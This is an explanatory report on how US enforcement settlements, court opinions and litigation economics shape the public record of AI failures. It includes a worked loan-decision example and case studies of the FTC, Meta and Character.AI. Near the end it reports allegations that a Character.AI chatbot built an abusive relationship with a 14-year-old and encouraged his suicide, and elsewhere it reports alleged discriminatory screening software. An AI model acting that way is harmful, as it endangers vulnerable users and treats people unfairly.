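# What enforcement settlements reveal and hide about real AI failures

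## Settlements as evidence about AI: the basic terms

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal case or an investigation without a trial verdict. In the United States, regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have settled disputes over software that screens tenants, filters job applicants, prices insurance or matches shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves. Companies seldom publish accounts of how such systems went wrong, so the settlement papers often become the main public record, and writers cite them as examples of the harm AI does.

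When a settlement agreement describes an AI system that harmed people, a reader can be certain only that an agency or a plaintiff made the accusation and that the company agreed to make a payment or change its conduct to end the matter. How far the reader can trust the account of the harm depends on who wrote the document and who checked it. Whether the reader can learn anything about AI from the case depends on how the software reached its decisions, which cannot be determined from the label "AI" alone.

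### The papers a case leaves behind

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, generally keeps its investigations non-public before a complaint, according to an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) & Privacy Act (PA) Handbook* (2025) lists investigative records among the non-public files that people commonly request. Outsiders therefore start with the complaint, without the emails, test results or code that investigators may have collected.

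In a complaint, lawyers for the agency or the plaintiff set out what they say the defendant did and which laws that broke. The FTC may issue one when it has "reason to believe" that someone has violated the law. The agency decides whether the case meets that threshold, before any judge has weighed the evidence. Complaints are usually public but can be hard to find. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched two legal databases and the open web and found 15 actions. They warn that agencies differ in what they make public and that state court filings often never reach a digital archive.

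If the two sides then settle, the form of the agreement determines how much checking it gets. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach as contempt. Both sides negotiate the text, the judge reviews it, and the public can normally read it in the court file. *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.* (2014), a federal appeals ruling from the Second Circuit, addressed how closely the judge may review such a settlement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, had accused Citigroup of misleading investors about who picked the mortgage assets in a fund. Citigroup admitted nothing but agreed to give up $160 million in profits and to pay $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve the deal without "cold,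 hard, solid facts".

The appeals court threw out that refusal. A judge should check that the decree is lawful, that its terms are clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint and that it is free of collusion and corruption. If the decree includes an injunction, the judge must also ask whether it would harm the public interest. The court reasoned that trials are primarily about the truth while consent decrees are "primarily about pragmatism," so the judge may not insist on proof that the allegations are true.

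Judges can sometimes ask for more information. In *United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Local 580* (2026), the Second Circuit let stand a refusal to enter a decree that would have wound down decades of supervision over an ironworkers' union, which the government had sued for race discrimination. The union had not produced its job-referral records for 2009 to 2018, and the economist who found no significant racial gap in referrals had only about a year of usable data. But the union had already been held in contempt several times, sometimes over record-keeping. A judge has much less reason to press for records when a company is settling for the first time.

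An agency issues a consent order under its own authority, without a court. At the FTC, the company signs an agreement and gives up its right to judicial review. The commission then puts the proposed order on the public record, normally for 30 days of comment, before deciding whether to make it final. The agency that made the accusation therefore also approves the settlement. The order is easiest to understand alongside the complaint, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) expressly allows the complaint to be used in interpreting the order's terms.

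An assurance, short for assurance of discontinuance or of voluntary compliance, is an agreement state attorneys general use in which a company promises to stop or change a practice. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest is a typical negotiated agreement. Both sides helped draft it, and it takes effect when filed in a state court, without any ruling on the facts. The public can read the assurance, but the office must keep confidential the protected information that Earnest handed over.

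Private plaintiffs and companies can settle by contract. Rakoff remarked in the Citigroup case that they need never agree on the facts, since the plaintiff only has to dismiss the complaint. No outsider checks the contract and the parties often keep it secret, so the public sees only the accusation and a notice that the case is over. A class action settlement, however, typically stops class members from suing later, so a judge must hold a hearing and find the terms fair, reasonable and adequate.

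Agency staff then write a press release, which nobody outside the agency checks and which probably reaches far more readers than the order does. Press releases tend to omit the order's qualifiers. A 2026 headline on the SEC's *Press Releases* page reports that eight entities used fake crypto trading platforms "to steal" more than $37 million. The headline does not include the word "alleged", and only the agency's name at the front marks it as one side's account.

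The defendant writes the compliance report, which describes how it is carrying out the settlement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance procedure*, the FTC may require a first report along with the proposed agreement. That report enters the public record only if the commission accepts the settlement, and the company can ask to keep any part of it confidential. Earnest must send the Massachusetts office a written report and then annual ones for three years, but the assurance does not require them to be published. This is unfortunate for anyone studying AI, because a later report may be the only place where a company says how its repaired system performed.

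A judgment after a trial differs from all of these because both sides have presented evidence and challenged the other's, a judge or jury has decided, and a higher court can review the result. The FTC has an internal equivalent, in which an administrative law judge hears a contested case and issues findings of fact, and the losing side can appeal. Judgments are normally public. A "consent judgment", however, is a settlement in the form of a judgment, and its contents come from the parties' agreement.

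### Allegations, findings and admissions

An allegation is what a regulator or plaintiff says happened, before any trial has tested it. A finding is a conclusion about facts that a court, inquiry or investigator reaches after weighing evidence. Settled orders can blur the line, because some agencies put "findings" in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has called the findings in its settlements "uncontested" since 1998, as it recounts in the Federal Register's *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements in Administrative and Civil Proceedings* (2026). This means that the agency wrote them and the defendant agreed not to contest them. In a settled order against COR, a firm that clears securities trades, the SEC added a footnote explaining that the findings followed from the firm's settlement offer and did not bind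 anyone else. Under the FTC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a company settling a complaint either admits the findings that the staff propose, or admits only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and waives findings. So unless the defendant has admitted the facts, a finding in a settled order deserves about as much weight as an allegation.

A no-admission clause is a settlement term stating that the defendant does not concede the allegations. Earnest also denied them, saying that it signed to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. From 1972 the SEC would not settle with a defendant who insisted on publicly denying the charges, and the CFTC adopted a similar policy in 1998. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) ended the older policy in May 2026, and the CFTC ended its own in June. Neither agency knew of any case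 it had tried to reopen because a defendant broke a promise not to deny the charges. Both still allow settlements without an admission. A no-admission clause is almost no evidence of whether the harm occurred, since a company would want one however strong or weak its defence. The agency's allegation is better evidence, much stronger than a rumour though weaker than a finding. Agencies normally investigate before bringing a case, often with legal power to demand documents, and the SEC describes filing as a sign that it intends to prove its facts.

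### One loan application, three kinds of software

Even a fully proven case may involve software that learned nothing from data. Automated decisions can come from hard-coded rules, hand-weighted scores or learned models. An invented example shows how these differ. Dana wants to refinance a student loan. She has never missed a payment, earns a moderate salary, started her present job eight months ago and went to a college whose former students often default on their loans. She applies to three lenders, and all three send the same letter, which says, "We cannot approve your application at this time."

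The first lender uses a hard-coded rule, an instruction that people wrote and the software carries out exactly. One line of the program declines anyone with less than twelve months in their current job. Dana's salary and payment record played no part in the decision. An employee who opens the program can see the cause at once and fix it by deleting the line or changing the twelve to a six. If the lender kept its application records, it can also list everyone else the rule declined.

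At the second lender, staff have built a hand-weighted score, a formula whose inputs and weights people chose without fitting them to data. Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 70:

score = 40 × payment record + 25 × income + 15 × time in job + 20 × college

Dana gets 1.0 for her payment record, 0.6 for income, 0.4 for time in job and 0.2 for her college, where a high default rate means a low value. Her score is 40 + 15 + 6 + 4 = 65, and she fails. No single line caused the refusal, but the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. She lost 16 of the 20 possible points on the college input. If the lender drops that input and scales up the other weights to total 100 again, her score becomes 61 ÷ 80 × 100, or about 76, and she passes. The lender can fix the problem by choosing better weights, and staff can recalculate every past application to see who else would have passed.

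The third lender uses a learned model, a system whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data. A training program took the records of 50,000 old loans and adjusted thousands of parameters until the model's predictions matched, as closely as it could, who had repaid and who had not. The model gives Dana a 12% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The engineers can print out every parameter, but the printout doesn't explain why she was refused, so they change her details and run the model again. With two years in her job instead of eight months, her figure falls to 11%. With a different college it falls to 9%, which would get her the loan. The engineers then remove the college input and retrain the model. The new version puts her at 11%, still too high for a loan, because her postcode and employer together carry much of the same information as her college.

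The lender has to test this model on many applications to learn how it treats people in general. Say it approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a substantial difference. Chien and colleagues caution that machine-learning researchers rely on this rule too heavily. Courts generally also consider whether chance could explain the gap and whether the challenged practice caused it. Investigators can add paired tests, in which they submit profiles that differ only in a protected characteristic such as race.

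Dana could not tell any of this from her letter, nor could a regulator who sees only refusals. Yet the difference determines what can be learned from a case. Anyone with access to a rule can read it and delete it, though the lender still needs data to find out which groups it affects most. Even the makers of a learned model have to test it to find out what it does, and test it again after each repair. A settlement over a twelve-month rule is evidence about a lender's policy and careless automation, but not about how trained systems fail, even if the agency's lawyers call the software AI, as broad legal definitions can allow. Real lenders also combine methods. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes a process at Earnest that had automatic knockout rules, a scorecard with human-chosen weights and further models, so a single refusal could have come from any of them. Other cases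 concern claims about the software rather than its decisions. They allege AI washing, meaning a false or unsupported claim that a product uses AI or that its AI performs well.

These distinctions matter most when researchers count AI failures. To judge which failures are common, researchers use incident databases, which are public catalogues of reported harms or near-harms linked to AI. A database can list a settlement as an AI incident whether the cause was a trained model, ordinary code or sales material.

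## Which failures become legal cases, and which cases settle

Most people harmed by an automated system probably never bring a case, so there is nothing to settle. Dana, the invented loan applicant, might not bring one because her three refusal letters gave no reason and did not mention software. She may assume that she earns too little.

### From a harm to a complaint

To complain of unfair treatment, Dana would have to know how the lender treated other people, which a single applicant cannot see. She would also have to suspect that an algorithm was involved, and Chien and colleagues note that companies sometimes never tell people this. Public data can help mortgage applicants, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US mortgage lenders to report data on their loans. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 cited research based on those reports.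 Tenants and job applicants rarely have comparable data.

Suppose Dana does work out that the lender refused her loan because of her college. The refusal can be based on a wrong prediction and still be legal, because a lender may generally refuse people for a poor reason as long as it is not a forbidden one. To claim discrimination, she must connect the refusal with a protected characteristic. She could allege disparate treatment, meaning that the lender discriminated on purpose. Some laws also allow claims of disparate impact, which require no proof of intent, when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, points out that constitutional equal protection claims do require proof of intent, which is extremely hard to find in an opaque algorithm.

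A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. If an engineer catches a faulty model the day before launch, nobody can sue over the thousands of people it would have turned away. Such near-misses matter a great deal to safety researchers but hardly ever reach a court. Other disputes leave the courts early because the customer's contract requires private arbitration or because the company is based outside the court's jurisdiction.

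Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused any harm. Yu and Hutson found the same pattern in other cases about recommendation systems.

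Money also affects which failures become legal cases. Few lawyers will take on a software company over one refused loan, so people with small losses usually need a class action, which combines many similar claims and can be difficult to organise. When policyholders accused Allstate of charging minority customers too much, the insurer held no records of its customers' race, so nobody could send notices to the people the case was about.

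Lawyers prefer claims that are easier to prove. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their facial geometry without consent, and they can win without showing that the software made a mistake. Of the 25 opinions on biometric technology that Yu and Hutson found, 23 concerned privacy. The opinions therefore contain very little about facial recognition errors, such as misidentifying shoppers.

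An agency can avoid some of these obstacles because it does not need to have been injured itself, and a customer's arbitration clause generally does not bind it. But its officials still have to decide that the case is worth bringing.

### AI in federal court opinions

To study which AI disputes reach one part of the legal system, Yu and Hutson collected opinions, the written decisions in which judges explain their rulings, from GovInfo, the US government's online repository. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", most recently on April 25, 2026, and found 727 opinions with the search term in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The remaining 559 date from 2006 onwards, and the number of AI-related cases has more than doubled since 2023.

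The team developed a list of topics by reading five random batches of ten opinions, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the rest. Two people checked another 50 by hand. Agreement on the topic reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The last column below leaves out the largest group.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 not about AI in legal proceedings |
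|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity (discrimination) | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Most opinions in the largest group concern people who filed court papers written by AI. In the other 342, corporations were defendants in 77%. The plaintiffs were individuals in 44%, corporations in 40% and government bodies in 6%, and most corporate plaintiffs sued over intellectual property. In 136 of the 342, the court did not specify what kind of AI was involved.

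The 22 discrimination opinions include *Mobley v. Workday*, about hiring software that allegedly screened out applicants over 40, and a suit against a property manager accused of showing its housing advertisements only to Facebook users aged 50 and under. Yu and Hutson compared this group with the AI Incident Database as it stood on March 16, 2026. The database had 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation and 32 of unequal performance across groups, which together made up 14.88% of all incidents. The comparable figure for opinions was 4.69%, so discrimination's share of incidents appears to be about 3.2 times its share of opinions.

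The 4.69% figure needs correcting, however. It is 22 out of 469, and the topic counts add up to 469 only if AI in legal proceedings accounts for 127 opinions instead of 217. The correct total appears to be 559, which is both 727 minus 168 and the sum of the seven topic counts in the text. With that total, discrimination falls to 3.94% of opinions and the ratio rises to 3.8.

But opinions about chatbot-written court papers are of little use for measuring how often courts hear about discrimination by AI. Without them, discrimination makes up 22 of 342 opinions, or 6.43%, and its share of incidents is 2.3 times its share of opinions. Only two incidents in the database come close to intellectual property disputes. Without that topic as well, discrimination makes up 22 of 207 opinions, or 10.6%, and the ratio drops to 1.4. It then seems fair to remove the incidents that have no counterpart in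 court, namely 261 system failures and 84 cases of mass disinformation or surveillance. That leaves discrimination with 147 of 641 incidents, or 22.9%, and the ratio rises to 2.2.

Discrimination is less common in the opinions every time, but the size of the gap varies, and relabelling a few of the 22 opinions would change it again. Some discrimination claims may also be counted under other topics, because each opinion is assigned only one topic while plaintiffs often plead several legal theories. The database isn't a random sample of harms either, because reports are filtered before they reach it.

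The search probably missed relevant cases too. It left out opinions that used "algorithm" or "automated decision system" but neither search term, which could easily affect disputes over tenant scores or insurance prices. It also left out state courts and cases that settled before a federal judge wrote an opinion. Judges often write opinions before a case is decided, when they rule on an early motion and the plaintiff's allegations are the only account of the facts. The parties may settle later. One case in the collection, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, ended in a settlement.

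### Why clear failures tend to settle

Once a case is under way, the two sides can go to trial or make a deal. The classic account of that choice comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, who argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, a case goes to trial when

(Pp − Pd) × J > C − S

Here Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and J is the sum at stake. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. The right-hand side is therefore the money they would save by settling.

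Suppose a group of renters sues a tenant-screening company for $1 million. A trial would cost each side $100,000 and a settlement $20,000, so settling would save each side $80,000. The renters think they have a 50% chance of winning, so they expect $500,000 from a trial before costs and will accept no less than $420,000 to settle. The company puts their chance at 16%, so it expects to lose $160,000 before costs and will pay no more than $240,000 to settle. No sum suits both sides, so they go to trial. The formula gives the same answer because the difference between their estimates, 34% of $1 million, is $340,000, which is more than the $160,000 the two sides together would save by settling.

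Now suppose the failure is blatant and both sides have seen the test results that prove it. The renters put their chance of winning at 99.9% and the company puts it at 97.7%. The renters will accept anything above $919,000 and the company will pay up to $1,057,000, so they settle. Their disagreement about the odds is worth only $22,000, much less than the cost of a trial.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) describes a model that places each case on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side estimates the case's position with a random error that follows a bell curve. When a case is close to the standard, a disagreement of one standard deviation can separate the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Two or three standard deviations away, the same disagreement separates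 them by only about 2 points, because both sides can see who would win.

Blatant failures tend to settle, usually without an admission or any independent findings, so debatable ones make up a larger share of the cases that go to trial. Someone who read only trial judgments could conclude that automated systems seldom fail in obvious ways. But hopeless claims also settle, for very little. A settlement alone is therefore not proof of a serious failure, and the amount paid is informative only when compared with what was at stake.

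Companies often have more to lose than the plaintiff can gain, which makes settlement even more likely. Suppose that losing the close case would also bring follow-up lawsuits, raising the company's possible loss to $2.5 million. At a 16% chance of losing, its expected loss is $400,000, and it will now pay up to $480,000 to settle. The renters still want only $420,000, so even this close case settles instead of going to trial.

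The claim that settled cases differ from tried ones does not depend on the model's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials if both sides have equal stakes and can predict outcomes accurately. Much of the criticism of the model concerns that prediction. Most studies find a different win rate, although few can check whether the two conditions hold.

More seriously, the model assumes that two sides will always find a deal if one exists, but real negotiators bluff and misjudge each other. Gelbach (2016) writes that this settlement rule fell out of favour because it is hard to derive from the choices of people pursuing their own interests. Newer models are instead based on what each side knows. A software company has its own logs and test results, while the plaintiffs mostly have to guess. If the plaintiffs make one final offer, a company that knows it is at fault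 will be more willing to accept than one with a good defence. Clear failures still settle, but the cases that reach trial now involve strong defences more often than close calls. In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018), both sides have partial information, and close cases are again the most likely to reach trial.

Priest and Klein also overestimated how many cases settle. They saw that about 1% of US cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% had settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds. Barkai and Kent's *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation* found that 88% of tort cases in Hawaii's circuit courts settled, compared with about half of most other civil cases. Judges therefore rule on more disputes than Priest and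 Klein supposed, though a ruling on a motion may not address how the software behaved.

The direct evidence on whether clear cases settle more often is mixed. Klerman studied a period in the thirteenth century when judges began sending private criminal prosecutions to a jury even if the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had, the opposite of what one would expect if clear guilt led to settlement. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) used confidential records from New York and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, which may mean that there was little selection in which cases settled. It is reasonable to expect clear AI failures to settle more often than doubtful ones, but not to assume it in any particular field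 without checking.

### Evidence from medical malpractice

Comparing settled cases with tried ones requires an independent judgment of who was at fault in each. Researchers have done this in medicine, where reviewers can go back to the patient's file, but no comparable collection of cases seems to exist for AI.

*Relation Between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991), part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, examined how often an injury leads to a claim. It matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 with statewide data on claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom filed a claim. After weighting, the rate was 1.53%, or about one in 65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.2%.

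The team estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims. Dividing the claims by the injuries gives 13%, which is more than eight times too high as an estimate of the share of negligent injuries that led to claims, because most claims in the sample concerned events that did not meet the study's definition of negligent injury. Dividing the number of AI lawsuits by the number of AI incidents risks the same mistake.

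For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judge whether a medical error had caused the injury. The doctors found no error in 37% of the claims. Claims that involved an error were less likely to go to trial (10%) than those that did not (23%). As a result, 117 of the 208 claims that ended in a verdict, or 56%, involved no error.

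In the same data, patients received money out of court in 748 claims, and 614 of those (82%) involved an error, compared with 63% of all the claims with a judgment about error. Payments after a verdict were no more reliable as a sign of error, with errors in 39 of 50. A paid malpractice settlement was therefore fairly good evidence of a real mistake, whatever the parties admitted on paper. The lack of a payment was weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because about one claim in six involved an error but ended with no money for the patient.

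The reviewers behind these figures could see how each claim had ended, which may have made them more likely to find an error where the insurer had paid. When a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement on whether there had been an error was only moderate (kappa 0.63). The results fit an explanation based on unequal information better than Priest and Klein's original account. More than half of the claims without an error showed little or no evidence of one, so they were hardly close calls. Doctors who knew they had done nothing wrong had good reason to hold out for a trial.

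The comparison with AI is strongest on the gap between harms and claims, which may well be wider for software. A patient at least knows that treatment took place and can ask for the records, while Dana has only a form letter. Studdert and colleagues also studied mostly severe injuries. 80% involved death or significant or major disability, and the average payment was about $485,000. Payments that large attract lawyers, but a rejected rental application usually does not.

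The 82% figure is much harder to apply to AI cases. It comes from malpractice claims that experienced insurers assessed one by one, in a field with established standards of care. A company accused of using a biased algorithm may have no agreed standard to meet, and may pay mainly to avoid handing over its code. Regulators also choose which companies to pursue and may want a change in conduct more than money, so neither the malpractice figures nor the sums in Priest and Klein's model describe their cases very well.

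### The FTC's review of its own orders

A regulator's choices can change the enforcement record even when the technology stays the same. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new federal AI policy, and the resulting AI Action Plan was published that July. It told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration, as well as the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and, where appropriate, to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025), more than a dozen final orders, decrees and injunctions were subject to the review.

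The first order to be set aside was a consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The FTC had brought the case in September 2024 as one of five in Operation AI Comply. It alleged that Rytr's feature for writing testimonials and reviews gave subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating customer reviews, and the order became final in December 2024. The FTC set it aside on December 22, 2025, by a 2–0 vote and with Rytr's consent. Broadband Breakfast, a news site, reported that the two voters were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission and that both were Republicans.

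The argument for the original order is straightforward. A tool that writes customer reviews without checking whether the customer's experience was real makes fake reviews easier to produce, and shoppers have little chance of spotting them. An agency can also act against the supplier instead of chasing thousands of anonymous users.

In 2025 the commissioners answered that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarises their reasoning. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive or that it had reason to know its users would break the law. The commissioners concluded that an order with no violation behind it could not benefit consumers and burdened innovation. The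 FTC's consumer-protection director objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The objection is serious because people can misuse almost any writing tool. It applies less to a feature designed specifically for reviews, although honest customers might want help with those too.

Neither FTC decision determined how the software had performed. The commissioners of 2024 and 2025 disagreed about law and policy, and no trial had established how many false reviews, if any, Rytr's customers published. A researcher who counted the case as an AI failure in 2024 and removed it a year later would have recorded a change of view at the FTC, since the alleged facts had stayed the same.

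The larger effect may be on the cases the FTC never brings. *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025) describes the plan as a turn away from oversight. DiResta instead describes narrower enforcement, in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. The later cases in that survey fit this description. They concern an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations, a detector of AI-written text whose accuracy was allegedly exaggerated, and business opportunities sold with unsupported promises of income.

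This emphasis is not entirely new. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff had described three of the five cases in Operation AI Comply as familiar kinds of deception. Rytr is also the only reversal that DiResta discusses. But if the policy lasts, AI washing will make up a growing share of the FTC's AI settlements, even if learned models harm as many people as before. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still pursue those harms if the victims find out about them.

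## What a settlement document discloses and what it leaves out

Settlements tend to have the same parts even when the cases are very different, because lawyers reuse the structure of earlier agreements. Suppose the attorney general of Dana's state investigates the third lender, whose learned model turned Dana down, and alleges that the model discriminates against Black applicants. The lender signs an assurance to end the matter.

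### The parts of an agreement

The assurance begins with the facts and laws that give the attorney general jurisdiction over the lender. These facts don't describe the software, but they may be the only ones the lender admits. The attorney general's lawyers cite the laws they can most easily enforce, and that choice limits what the rest of the agreement covers. If the model also makes poor predictions about people who have just changed jobs, the assurance will probably omit this because it breaks no law.

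The definitions come next. The attorney general wants a broad definition of "algorithm" so that the lender cannot escape its obligations by changing software. A phrase such as "any computational process that makes or assists a credit decision" covers a learned model, a hand-weighted score and a twelve-month employment rule. A reader can therefore learn from the definition which systems the lender must control from now on, but not which kind it was using when it refused Dana.

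The alleged facts contain most of what an outsider wants to know. The attorney general needs enough of them to show that the lender broke each law, and may have little reason to add more. The lender's lawyers will try to keep out any numbers that other states or rejected applicants could use in later lawsuits. For example, a draft might give approval rates of 60% for white applicants and 42% for Black applicants, while the signed version mentions only "unlawful disparities". The lender's denial, which follows the alleged facts, also protects it in those lawsuits and contains no information about the model.

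Payments are hard to interpret because the law may cap them. In 2022, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 to settle with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements on Facebook. Chien and colleagues note that this was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, so it could not have been larger however many people the advertisements failed to reach. Without a cap, the sum may depend on what the company can afford and how badly it wants the case to end.

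The conduct terms, which list what the company must do or stop doing, are often the most informative part for an engineer. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the differences between the "Eligible Audiences" for housing advertisements and the "Actual Audiences". A reader can infer that the alleged problem arose partly when Meta's own software chose which eligible people would see an advertisement. Meta also agreed to measure the differences by race using a method that estimates race from surname, location and census data, which suggests that it had no direct records of users' race.

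Allstate's 2007 settlement is much less helpful because the documents do not describe how the new pricing algorithm the insurer agreed to adopt was developed. Chien and colleagues could only assume that the designers had tried to balance fairness against business needs. Conduct terms can also mislead, because agencies reuse terms from earlier orders and companies prefer to promise things they already do. A promise to test for bias every year therefore doesn't prove that the company had never tested before.

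The reporting duties specify what the company must measure and who receives the results. If Dana's lender has to report its approval rates by race every quarter, the attorney general evidently expects those rates to show whether the repair has worked. The lender will want to send as few reports as possible and keep them confidential.

In the release, the attorney general gives up claims over the lender's past conduct. The period it covers may be the best available clue to how long the system ran. In a class action, the class definition may also be the closest thing to a count of the people affected. But a company wants the broadest release it can get, so the period may include years when the model worked properly or did not yet exist.

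### Missing technical details

An engineer at another bank could read the assurance and still not know whether their own bank's model had the same fault. Settlements usually omit the type of model and the data it learned from. They rarely give error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the model made more mistakes about Black applicants or refused more of them for some other reason. They also often leave out the number of people affected and the company's internal tests, which might show that staff knew about the problem before launch. If the lender bought the model from a vendor that the assurance does not name, the vendor's other customers may never learn that they are using the same model.

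The parties negotiate some of these details out of the settlement, and trade secret law protects others, because a company can argue that competitors would profit from knowing how its model works. In a lawsuit, a judge may issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts study confidential documents but forbids them to share the contents. If someone files one of those documents as an exhibit, the judge may seal it to keep it out of the public file. An expert witness may therefore know why a model failed but be barred from explaining it publicly.

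Compliance reports often go only to the regulator, and new laws on reporting AI incidents may not help outsiders much. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act does not require authorities to publish the serious incident reports they receive. The reporting laws in California and, from 2027, New York do not require public disclosure either.

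A settlement document sometimes omits information because the regulator never had it. Agencies can issue subpoenas, but Chien and colleagues write that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent data, because they kept poor records or are deliberately withholding material. Most academic tests for fairness assume the investigator has all the training data. An investigator with only some of the records can reach a different conclusion from one who has them all.

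Suppose Dana's lender replaced its model after a year, and 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people applied under each version. The first version approved 600 white and 360 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. The second approved 600 and 480, a ratio of 0.80. Over both years, the approval rates were 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70. If the lender deleted the first year's logs, investigators would see only the 0.80, which meets the four-fifths threshold, and the case might end without any allegation about race. Chien and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to reconstruct old models from fragments of code and deployment logs, and to work out the minimum records an audit needs.

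Chien and colleagues concluded that the records that become public are too scattered for any realistic combination of searches to find every investigation or lawsuit. If a company never disclosed that it used an algorithm, a settlement over its decisions may not mention software, in which case no search for AI cases will find it.

### The Character.AI settlements

Private settlements can disclose far less than an assurance. A recent example is Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies on which people talk to AI characters created by the company or by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021.

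In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The suit alleged that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had developed an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with him and encouraged him to take his own life, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Garcia also argued that Google had helped create the technology, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

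Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the Colorado and New York complaints in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025). The complaints concern a 13-year-old girl who died in 2023 and two teenagers who survived. In them, the families accuse the company and its founders of knowingly designing and marketing predatory chatbots for children, with Google's help.

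The Florida case produced one substantial ruling about the technology, in May 2025, when Judge Conway allowed most of the claims to go forward. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, which the First Amendment might protect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises that part of her analysis as cursory. Because she was ruling on an early motion, she made no findings about what the chatbot did.

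On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that the two sides had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) notes that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to Law360, a law firm seeking a share of the fees complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal.

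The public therefore has no list of conduct terms, nor any of the other parts that Dana's assurance contained. It does have the court papers from before the settlement. Garcia (2025) included her amended complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it with her testimony before the US Senate.

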